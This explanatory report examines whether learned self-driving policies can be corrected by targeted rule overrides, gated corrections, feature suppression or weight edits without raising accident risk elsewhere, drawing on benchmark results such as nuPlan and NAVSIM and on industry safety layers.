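# Whether a learned driving policy can be corrected by targeted rule overrides without raising accident risk elsewhere

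## What a learned driving policy is and what it means to override one of its rules

A learned driving policy is a neural network, trained on data, that turns sensor readings and the vehicle's own state into a planned path or control commands. Because nobody writes its behaviour down in advance, training can leave it with habits that its makers do not want. Engineers may try to correct such a habit with a targeted override, which is meant to change what the policy does in that one kind of situation and nowhere else. Whether this can work without making the car more dangerous in other situations is disputed.

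A car might brake hard on a clear motorway whenever it nears the shadow of an overpass. Its engineers want it to stop braking for the shadow but still brake for a dark lorry that has broken down under the same bridge.

The car is hypothetical, but drivers often complain of real cars braking for hazards that are not there (false braking, or "phantom braking"). In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), opened an investigation into unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints. The file listed no crashes then, but many owners told the agency that they had feared being hit from behind on a freeway, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reported that eleven French drivers have since filed a legal complaint over cars with automatic emergency braking.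 Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two fatal US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so false braking is only one possible cause. Simpler braking systems can also brake needlessly, so these cases do not show that a learned policy was to blame. Engineers would still want to remove the habit, because a needless stop in fast traffic is itself a hazard.

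### From camera picture to path

Most learned policies begin with imitation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the standard recipe. Developers collect many pairs of an observation $o_i$ (camera images, navigation command, the car's own motion) and the path $y_i$ that an expert driver then took. They adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until the policy $\pi_\theta$ comes as close as possible to those paths on average:

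$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. The objective contains no term for bridges, shadows or brakes. Whatever the policy does at an overpass is a by-product of fitting everything at once.

The simplest policies output one path, and the car follows it. This is awkward when two different manoeuvres are both sensible, because a single path has to represent both.

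Many newer planners therefore score a set of candidate paths. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a small, easy-to-follow planner of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It takes one front-camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The network encodes the motion and route in a single vector, and four processing blocks then add information from the image. The network uses the resulting vector to propose candidate paths, each a sequence of speeds and turning rates, and a motion model works out where each would take the car. A scoring module then scores every candidate, and the planner picks the one with the best score. If the overpass car had a policy like this, it would brake because a braking candidate scored better than the one that held its speed.

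Vision-language-action models also produce text. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents a model that takes images from several cameras, writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes, and plans the vehicle's path for about the next six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) examines a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. In that version, a vision-language model writes the explanation, and a separate module, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into acceleration and curvature values. The action expert uses the vision-language model's internal state, which covers both the images and the written words.

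A driving model's written explanation may not be the rule that determines its path, so an engineer who sees a mistake in "slowing for obstacle ahead" may not be able to fix the driving by correcting the sentence. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each part of the language model matters for the text and how much it matters for the path. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 of 36 and diverged in the later layers. When they chose which parts to remove based only on importance for the text, the explanations survived but the planned paths got worse.

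### What a braking rule is, and where to intervene

An engineer can find and edit the braking rule in a hand-written planner. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for simulated traffic, sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, so changing the formula changes the braking. A learned policy has no explicit braking rule to edit. "It brakes for overpass shadows" describes a pattern in its behaviour, just as "she slows down near schools" describes a pattern in a driver's.

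A regularity in the policy's behavior may not match our description of it exactly. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined GTRS, a planner that predicts separate scores for each candidate trajectory on qualities such as collisions, progress and traffic-light compliance. They found that internal signals that respond to a car directly ahead influenced all of the scores, including the one for traffic lights. They infer that the network treats a close lead car as partial evidence of a light, because such a car often means a junction in the training data. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the planner's "rule" about red lights is partly a rule about other cars, and weakening its response to either may weaken its response to the other.

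The image alone does not set off the behaviour either. Gagvani and colleagues fed their network 9,000 images, each combined with three route intents and two histories of recent motion, and measured what drove the variation in its internal signals. The image by itself accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interaction with route and motion accounted for a further 18.5%. The shares depend on the routes and histories they chose, but the overpass car could well brake for a shadow at motorway speed and ignore the same shadow in a slow queue.

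An engineer can step in at three places. An output override replaces or adjusts the policy's chosen action and leaves the network untouched. For the overpass car, that could be a check that limits braking when the map shows a bridge and the radar shows an empty lane. Another version, which Yang and colleagues call test-time refinement, picks among the frozen policy's own candidates with an outside scorer $v$:

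$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \mathcal{Y}(o)} v(o, y)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(o)$ is the set of candidates for observation $o$. If every candidate brakes, this version can only choose the gentlest.

Feature suppression changes the network's internal activity while it runs. The engineer finds a signal that rises with the shadow, usually by using a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits internal activity into separate, more readable signals), and sets that signal to zero or scales it down. Gagvani and colleagues showed that turning single signals like this up or down changed their planner's braking in a steady, predictable direction.

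A weight edit changes some of the stored parameters, without full retraining, so that the same image leads to a different path.

The three methods take effect under different conditions. An output override acts when a condition the engineer wrote is met. Suppression acts wherever the signal would have been active, which may include scenes that nobody looked at. Edited weights apply to every image the car receives, unless the engineer adds a switch between the old and new weights.

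### The ideal edit and its three tests

What the engineers want can be put exactly. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADS-Edit*, a benchmark for editing driving models, adopt a definition from research on language models. Write $f$ for the original policy, $f'$ for the edited one, $x$ for an input, and $S$ for the scope, meaning the set of situations in which the edit should change behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, the ideal edit satisfies

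$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y_{\text{new}}(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

The edited policy gives the new answer inside the scope $S$ and the old answer everywhere else. Any change in behaviour or risk outside $S$ is a side effect.

This gives three tests of an edit. Reliability is whether the edit works on the cases that prompted it, so that the car now holds its speed in the recordings where it used to brake. Generality is whether the correction carries over to similar cases, such as other bridges, a lower sun or the shadow of a sign gantry. Locality is the degree to which behaviour outside the edit's scope stays the same, and the broken-down lorry is a test of this.

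Two difficulties are specific to driving. The scope of a factual edit to a language model is a question and its paraphrases, but the scope of the overpass edit is "a shadow with nothing in it", a fact about the road that the policy must infer from sensor readings alone. A dark lorry in a dark shadow may also produce nearly the same image as the shadow alone, so the boundary of $S$ lies where the policy is least able to tell which situations belong to $S$.

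The other difficulty is choosing what to test as "everywhere else". Wang, Fang and colleagues measure locality with general-knowledge questions and questions about everyday pictures. None of these questions concerns another driving scene, so an edited model can pass the test and still have stopped braking for pedestrians. For a car, it is more informative to compare the original and edited policies across a wide range of traffic. This comparison identifies repaired scenarios, which only the edited policy passes, and new failures, which only the original passes.

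### Accident risk and test scores

Counting those scenarios still does not give the quantity that matters. Accident risk means expected crashes, weighted by severity, over the driving a vehicle actually does. For a policy $f$,

$$R(f) = \sum_{s} w(s) \sum_{k} c_k \, P_f(k \mid s)$$

where $w(s)$ is how often the car meets situation $s$, $P_f(k \mid s)$ is the probability that it then has a crash of type $k$, and $c_k$ is the weight for how bad that crash is.

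Counting failures can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 false brakings causes a rear-end collision and one in two missed obstacles causes a crash. A missed obstacle then causes as many crashes on average as 5,000 false brakings, ignoring severity. An edit that fixes false braking in fifty overpass scenarios and makes the car miss one obstacle would score well on a test, but it would lower accident risk only if overpass shadows are thousands of times more common on the road than that obstacle. They might be, but a test set whose mix of scenes differs from the road's can't show whether they are.

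### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the main benchmarks

An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with a recorded one, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine its next inputs, so small errors build up. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight drift from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the road. For the overpass car, an open-loop test starts every frame from where the human driver was, at full speed. It detects the plan to brake, but doesn't test how the policy responds once the car is at half speed under the bridge with traffic closing in behind.

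nuPlan is a widely used simulator for planners. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, leaving out night and heavy rain. It offers an open-loop test and two closed-loop ones. In the non-reactive version the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. *NuPlan* (2021), the benchmark's first description, warned that such traffic can simply drive into the tested car. In the reactive version, vehicles adjust their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, considered that formula too uniform and replaced it with learned traffic. nuPlan's closed-loop tests also have a gap that bears directly on the overpass. They give planners the positions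 of objects and a map, with no camera images to match the car's new position. A shadow exists only in the image, so the fault could not appear there.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) uses real images. In its original version, the policy receives one recorded moment and commits to a four-second plan, which a simple overhead simulation carries out while the other traffic replays as recorded. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage, which generates artificial camera views around the place where the human driver ended up, tests the policy again from each, and gives most weight to the views nearest the end of the policy's first plan. This checks, without running a full closed loop, whether a policy can recover from a deviation.

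The second version's score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. Its parts, as Cao and colleagues and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) set them out, are these:

| Sub-score | What it checks | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | No crash for which the car is to blame | Multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 |
| Drivable area | The car stays on the road | Multiplier: 0 or 1 |
| Driving direction | No wrong-way driving | Multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 |
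| Traffic lights | The car obeys signals | Multiplier: 0 or 1 |
| Progress | Distance gained, relative to a rule-based planner | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision | A safety margin to other road users | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping | No long drift from the lane centre | Weight 2 |
| History comfort | Smooth motion | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort | Successive plans agree in acceleration and jerk | Weight 2 |

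The score is the product of the four multipliers times the weighted average of the other five. A filter cancels a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. Running a red light brings the score to zero. A car that stops for a shadow and loses all its progress points, but makes no other mistakes, keeps 11 of 16 points and scores 0.69. If it also loses all the points for both comfort measures, it scores 0.44. The original NAVSIM also excuses some collisions as not the car's fault, for instance when the car is standing still. A car that has stopped for no reason and is then hit from behind, which is the accident Tesla owners said they feared, would lose progress points but receive no collision penalty.

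NAVSIM scores do not reflect the mix of ordinary driving either. Dauner and colleagues deliberately removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, a strategy that scored 79% on the unfiltered data and 22% on what remained. The filter makes the benchmark harder, but it discards much of the uneventful driving in which a new fault would have the most chances to appear.

Two comparisons found that such scores correlate strongly with closed-loop scores, but both compared one simulation with another. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 between their two-stage score, without three of its sub-scores, and nuPlan's closed-loop score. They claim no link to performance on real roads. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the original NAVSIM score with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop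 test in the CARLA simulator, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision sub-score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, against 0.83 for progress. However, the comparison covered just eight methods, and their collision sub-scores all fell between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little difference to measure. *DriveFuture* (2026) also separates EPDMS scores from before and after a correction to the human-driver filter, and figures from the two versions are not comparable.

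Researchers propose four ways to stop the overpass car from braking for shadows. Supporters of recoverability policy editing favour an output override, which changes the chosen action and leaves the network alone. Motzkus and Bernhard would suppress the internal signal behind the mistake, which they say avoids costly new data and retraining. Wang, Fang and colleagues would edit what the model has stored, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning is expensive and can erase other abilities. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues survey train the whole policy further, using a teacher's corrections, preferences between paths or rewards for good driving. NVIDIA's team did this with Alpamayo-R1.

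## The case for overriding the output and leaving the network alone

The argument for an output override is almost arithmetic. Engineers freeze the network, add a correction to the action it chooses, and put a switch on the correction. While the switch is off, the car does exactly what it did before. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, write the edited policy as

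$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state (the positions and speeds of the car and everything around it), $\pi(s)$ is the original policy's action, $\delta(s)$ is the correction, and the gate $g(s)$ is either 0 or 1. When the gate is closed ($g(s) = 0$), the second term is zero and the original action remains. Guan and Li call this preservation by construction. It removes the need to test whether the original behaviour survives in those states. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because it changes parameters used in every decision.

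This holds for any override with a gate, but it doesn't determine when the gate opens or what the correction then does. The overpass car's gate would have to open for an empty shadow and stay closed for a broken-down lorry, and freezing the network doesn't help with that.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a safety filter of this kind into three parts. A monitor measures how safe a proposed action is, a fallback policy supplies an alternative, and an intervention scheme decides what the car does. Existing systems differ mainly in what the monitor checks and what the fallback can do.

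### Hand-written rules on a learned policy

The idea is older than today's large driving models. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for what a careful driver owes to others on the road. One of them gives a safe following distance. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use this version of it:

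$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o} + v\,t$$

The first term is the car's own braking distance at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. The second is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking, and the third is how far the car travels during the delay $t$ before its brakes respond. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second, needs 90 metres to stop. An engineer can check such a rule on paper, which nobody can do with a network.

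Shielding, a related idea from research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), uses a checker to block actions that would break a safety specification. Some early shields worked during training. Guan and Li group shielding with runtime assurance, which checks each action just before the car carries it out.

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, put rules inspired by RSS on a learned motorway policy in the traffic simulator SUMO. Once a second, the policy chose among seven actions, such as changing lane or braking gently. One rule compared the time gap to the vehicle ahead with a minimum,

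$$\rho_s = \frac{2\,(v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{ahead}})}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the car can manage. If the gap was too short, the car braked at full force until it matched the other vehicle's speed. Another rule forbade a lane change whenever the next vehicle behind in the new lane was faster.

Without the rules, the car crashed in 2% to 4% of runs, depending on the conditions. With them it never crashed, and its average speed fell by at most 0.17 m/s. Each figure comes from 100 one-minute runs, so the true crash rate with the rules could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers also assumed that no vehicle on the motorway would stop suddenly. A car prone to false braking violates that assumption for the vehicles behind it.

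In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a similar design on public roads. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback layer. The layer rejects any plan that is too abrupt, breaks a traffic rule, leaves the road or comes too close to another road user's predicted position. It then generates alternatives that hold speed, keep a distance or stop, discards any that fail the same checks, and picks the one closest to the network's plan.

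In simulation, the layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and uncomfortable braking events from 312.8 to 24.2. The drop in uncomfortable braking matters for the overpass car because it suggests an override can remove unwanted braking as well as add braking. Passive driving, in which the car lagged well behind the human driver's recorded pace, rose from 213.9 events to 277.0. Other vehicles in this simulation could slow down to avoid a collision, so a needless stop would tend to be counted as passive driving rather than cause a rear-end collision.

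The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer had control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The network's behaviour was untouched for the rest, but an override that acts so often is a regular part of how the car drives. One simulated failure also showed that an override is limited by where the network has left the car. The layer had approved a plan that took the car close to the dividing line, and when an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

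### Checkers in commercial systems

Companies that run or sell self-driving systems now describe similar layers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths produced by the company's generative driving model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is also based on AI, checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop".

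Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends to the industry also favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description, one part of the main model generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same objects the model misses. Waymo's posts also give no figure for how often the layer intervenes, so they are better evidence of what experienced engineers choose to build than of how well it works.

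NVIDIA's software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI system for the core driving and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. According to NVIDIA's brief on Halos, its safety platform, the system outputs either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, unlike Waymo's. It takes the same approach with the Alpamayo models, which it pairs with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

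Mobileye has kept its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. The company's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a learned driving policy and mathematical safety models as parts of one system, and Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reported that Mobileye relies on RSS to handle planning errors. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified its safety approach in May 2026 for Level 4, meaning cars that need no human driver within set conditions.

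### What rule-based guards cost

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured both the benefits and the costs of such a guard. They attached five rules to TFv6, a frozen driving policy that uses cameras, lidar and radar. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each turns the current scene into a limit on the throttle, brake or steering. The guard then replaces the policy's command $x_0$ with the nearest command that respects all the limits:

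$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \,\in\, \mathcal{C}(o)} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{C}(o)$ is the set of commands that the rules allow for observation $o$. If $x_0$ is already in that set, nothing changes.

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that stages each hazard twice on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the car completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and with other vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The overall success figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while those with it come from the team's own runs, so a little of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

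The guard did some harm on routes that the policy already handled well. Clean completions fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on the familiar half of Fail2Drive, and from 99.0% to 94.8% on Bench2Drive, where the share of routes that went wrong rose about fivefold. The Fail2Drive breakdown suggests that most of the added failures were not crashes. The guard made the car slower there, raising speed-related penalties from 72.3% to 92.0% of routes and timeouts by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues explain that their guard can only slow the car and cannot create a safe path that the planner never proposed. *AutoAgent0* (2026) proposes a way around the second problem. If its verifier rejects every plan from the original policy, a separate recovery planner generates and revises new ones.

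The guard's designers also had to keep it from causing false braking. A simple rule that brakes for anything in a box ahead of the car would stop for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. They therefore limited the rule to obstacles near the policy's planned path.

Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) came closer to targeted overrides in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*. They added hand-designed conditions around a frozen camera-only planner, each for one situation in which they had seen it drive badly. The simplest safeguards keep a stationary car still until the vehicle ahead has moved away, stop the car behind other vehicles and keep its planned path on the road. In 3,625 simulated scenes of five seconds each, these safeguards reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision or a road departure from 103 to 90. But the average score, which depends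 on progress, fell from 0.936 to 0.924, because a car held still loses progress when the human driver would have set off.

On a hidden test of 1,000 other scenes, the same safeguards raised the average from 0.9205 to 0.9711. The mix of scenes is one likely reason for the discrepancy, since holding the car still reduces progress only where the human driver moved. If so, the same override can look harmful or helpful depending on how often the test triggers it.

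Shu and colleagues then added rules that let the car move again. One lets a standing car creep forward while a detector finds at least eight metres of free road. Of 541 scenes that began with the car standing, this rule raised the score in 232 and lowered it in none. It also halved the number of scenes in which the vehicle behind, replaying its recorded movements, ran into the car.

The complete system reduced the count of bad scenes to 45, but most of that gain came from a different component, a copy of the planner's final stage that the team had retrained to keep away from road edges. A gate selects this copy's plan by default while the car is moving, so the original network, though still frozen, no longer determines most of the driving. The version that removed the most failures therefore largely gave up the guarantee of unchanged behaviour.

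Many such filters handle vehicles behind the car poorly. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* gives the example of a monitor that measures how much room would be left if the car started braking now. By that measure, braking harder or sooner can never make things worse. This is sensible for avoiding whatever is ahead, but it doesn't account for the danger of being hit from behind after stopping for a shadow on a motorway. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that emergency braking may raise the risk of rear-end collisions if it triggers too often, and that runtime filters can hide a planner's weaknesses.

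An override for the overpass car has to suppress braking, whereas most of these guards add it. The rule itself is easy to write. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language for driving rules, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions, an action and an event that ends it. The paper applies the language to a hand-engineered planner, but the form would suit a learned one too. The map-and-radar check fits this form. Its condition is that the lane is empty, and it ends when the car reaches the far side of the bridge.

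The danger is that an override will trigger when it shouldn't. A rule that wrongly adds braking stops the car for no reason, but one that wrongly removes braking, because the radar has missed a lorry, makes the car drive into something the network had correctly braked for. The second mistake is usually much worse, so a rule that removes braking needs better evidence about the road than the network had.

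### How recoverability policy editing works

Guan and Li's method can increase speed as well as reduce it, and it learns from simulated driving when to do each. They start with the original policy's feasible set $\mathcal{F}_\pi$, which contains every state from which the policy, left alone, will never reach an unsafe state. In their driving tests, "unsafe" means a collision or leaving the drivable area. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside the feasible set.

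They find this set by working backwards from failures. Let $F^k(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ still counts as feasible after round $k$, and let $f_\pi(s)$ be the state one step later if the original policy drives. Every state that is safe at the moment starts with the value 1. Each round then applies

$$F^{k+1}(s) = \begin{cases} F^k\big(f_\pi(s)\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is safe now} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

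The first round rules out states one step away from a crash, the second rules out states two steps away, and so on. The states that are never ruled out make up the feasible set.

Some of the remaining states are beyond help, and others are not. The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ contains states outside the feasible set from which some series of corrections could bring the car back into it without a failure on the way. Guan and Li score each state by how fast a given correction policy gets the car back:

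$$G(s) = \begin{cases} \beta^{\tau} & \text{if the car returns after } \tau \text{ steps, before any failure} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not return} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so that a faster return scores higher. Training alternates between estimating $G$ for the current correction and adjusting the correction to increase $G$. The original network stays frozen throughout.

The correction is meant to return the car to states that the original policy can handle, not just to any safe place. In a toy example with a motorway, a slip road and a construction zone, the original policy could keep its lane only near the centre of the main road. From some positions on the slip road, a different policy could have driven on safely, but no correction could bring the car back to where the original policy was reliable. The method makes no corrections in those states. It extends the existing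 policy and does not try to teach it another way of driving.

In theory, the gate opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when the car returns to the feasible set. Real traffic has too many states to compute these sets exactly, so Guan and Li train neural networks to estimate $F$ and $G$. The gate opens when $F$ is below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1. It closes when $F$ rises above 0.9, and in between it stays as it is, so small changes don't flip it back and forth.

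The threshold for $G$ is low. Guan and Li use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a recovery that was certain to succeed would have to take about 230 steps before its score fell below 0.1. A score near 0.1 therefore usually means that recovery is unlikely, and the gate can open even then. This is reasonable if the original policy is about to crash, but risky if the estimate of $F$ is wrong and the policy was driving safely.

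Once the gate is open, the correction shifts the planned path forwards, backwards or sideways at four points between half a second and two seconds ahead. The shifts fade to zero before three seconds ahead.

### Speeding up at a red light

One of Guan and Li's examples comes from a recorded drive in the nuPlan data. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s. A vehicle from the side moves towards the main road and stops to let the car pass, but the car keeps slowing for the light. After 11.3 seconds the side vehicle starts moving again. The original policy brakes harder, and the two collide at 14.1 seconds.

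In the edited run, the estimate of $F$ falls below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds, and the gate opens and applies the correction. The gate closes at 9.9 seconds and opens twice more, from 11.4 to 12.3 seconds and from 12.9 to 13.2. In total, the correction is active for 2.1 seconds. It raises the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and moves its path to the left, and the car clears the other vehicle by 0.53 metres. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections and reran the scene, the car crashed. Without the third, it still cleared the other vehicle by 0.45 metres.

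A guard that can only brake could not have produced this solution, because the original policy was already braking, and braking led to the crash. But traffic rules are meant to stop cars from accelerating towards a red light. Because "unsafe" covers only collisions and road departures, a car that avoided a crash by running the light would count as a success. Guan and Li report traffic-rule compliance scores only for scenarios in which the original policy was already safe.

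The side vehicle in this example replayed its recorded movements, so it could not respond when the car changed speed. A real driver who saw the car speed up might have waited or, if already committed to going, accelerated too. With a margin of half a metre, either reaction could change the outcome. Guan and Li do not specify whether the surrounding traffic in their larger test reacted or was also replayed.

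### The test on 1,708 scenarios

The larger test used 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original policy failed 244 scenarios. The gated policy fixed 117 of those failures, or 48.0%, and stayed safe in 1,451 of the 1,464 scenarios the original had passed.

For comparison, Guan and Li used reinforcement learning to fine-tune all of the original policy's parameters on the same training data. The fine-tuned policy repaired 45.5% of the failures, nearly as many as the gate did. It stayed safe in only 871 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original had passed. These figures give the following totals:

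| | Original policy | Gated override | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired scenarios | – | 117 | about 111 |
| Old failures that remain | 244 | 127 | about 133 |
| New failures | – | 13 | 593 |
| All failures out of 1,708 | 244 | 140 | about 726 |

Guan and Li describe their result as a 48% reduction in safety incidents under the original policy, but that figure is the repair rate, which leaves out new failures. Counting those, the total fell by 43%, which is still a large improvement, with nine scenarios repaired for every new failure. Fine-tuning caused more than five new failures for each repair and almost tripled the total.

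The gated policy also left the style of driving nearly unchanged. In scenarios the original policy had passed, the gated policy's average scores for risk, staying on the road, comfort, efficiency and compliance all differed from the original's by less than half a point out of 100. Fine-tuning made the car more efficient but considerably worse on risk, comfort and compliance.

The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though, because the training data consisted only of scenarios in which the original policy drove unsafely. All the network's parameters were updated without any examples of ordinary driving. Guan and Li mention common remedies, such as keeping some of the original training objective or penalising departures from the initial model, but their description of the fine-tuned policy includes neither. The result is good evidence that naive fine-tuning on failures can ruin a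 driving policy, but much weaker evidence against careful retraining.

### Why the gate caused new failures

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in either the feasible or the recoverable set. The 13 new failures do not contradict the proof, because the tested system does not meet its conditions. The theorem assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, but in traffic the next state also depends on what other people decide to do. It also assumes that the gate uses the exact sets, but the tested gate uses neural estimates with chosen thresholds.

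Those estimates come from simulated drives of limited length. If a drive ended without a failure, every state in it counted as feasible, even if a crash would have followed a moment later. The network that estimates $F$ can also be wrong about scenes unlike its training data. If it underestimates the danger, the gate stays closed and the original failure goes ahead. This happened in at least some of the 17% of originally unsafe scenarios in which the gate never opened. The network can also overestimate the danger, which opens the gate and applies an unneeded correction while the original policy is driving safely.

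The published figures give an estimate of how dangerous those false alarms are. The gate opened in 85 of the 1,464 originally safe scenarios (5.81%). In the others it stayed closed, so the car drove as before. If the simulation is deterministic, all 13 new failures must be among those 85, which means the override caused a failure in about 15% of the drives where it stepped in but the car would have finished safely without it.

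The override's safety depends much more on how rarely the gate opens by mistake than on how well the correction works when it opens. Whether the override removes more failures than it causes also depends on how often the original policy fails, which was one scenario in seven in this test. At the same rates of repair and new failure, the override would cause more failures than it removed if the original policy failed fewer than about one scenario in 55, although false alarms would probably be rarer in easier traffic. Even a justified intervention changes the car's position, so the untouched policy then faces situations it would not otherwise have met.

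Guan and Li's method, as built, would probably not correct the overpass car. Braking for a shadow on an empty road causes neither a collision nor a road departure, so those states would count as feasible and the gate would stay closed. Engineers could add needless braking to the definition of "unsafe" and retrain the system. But the network that estimates $F$ takes the original policy's internal features as input. If the shadow and the dark lorry look almost the same in those features, the gate will be no better than the policy at distinguishing them.

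## The case for suppressing an internal feature

An output override leaves the network's mistake in place. The overpass car would still plan to brake at every shadow, and a separate check would have to block the plan every time. Supporters of feature suppression want to remove the cause instead. A network represents a scene as hundreds of numbers, which together define a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the car has learned to treat shadows as obstacles, some direction in that space should represent "shadow ahead", and activity along it should make braking more likely. Suppressing that activity would keep the shadow from triggering the brakes.

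Suppressing an internal feature works only if the unwanted behaviour has its own direction in the network's activations and nothing else the car needs, such as its response to a real lorry, depends on that direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder exposes a feature

Engineers can't usually find such a direction by looking at single neurons. A neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network learns more features than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features.

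Engineers freeze the driving network, record a vector $x$ from one of its layers in many scenes, and train two small mappings on those vectors. The encoder $E$ turns $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, a list of numbers that are mostly zero. The decoder $D$ rebuilds the original vector from the code:

$$\hat{x} = Dz = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each unit $i$ of the code has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $z_i$ is the strength of that direction in the current scene. Training adjusts both mappings to minimise the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

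$$\lVert x - D\,E(x) \rVert^2$$

A common way to make the code sparse is to keep only its $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. This forces the autoencoder to represent each scene with a few units. Engineers then look at the scenes that activate a unit most strongly and give the unit a label, such as "car ahead".

To suppress a unit, they set its value to zero, decode the altered code and pass the result to the rest of the network. Motzkus and Bernhard replace the original vector with the rebuilt one, so their planner runs on a slightly inaccurate copy even when they suppress nothing. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, work on robot arms and add only the difference that the edit makes. With the altered code written as $z'$, zeroing unit $i$ gives

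$$x' = x + Dz' - Dz = x - z_i\, d_i$$

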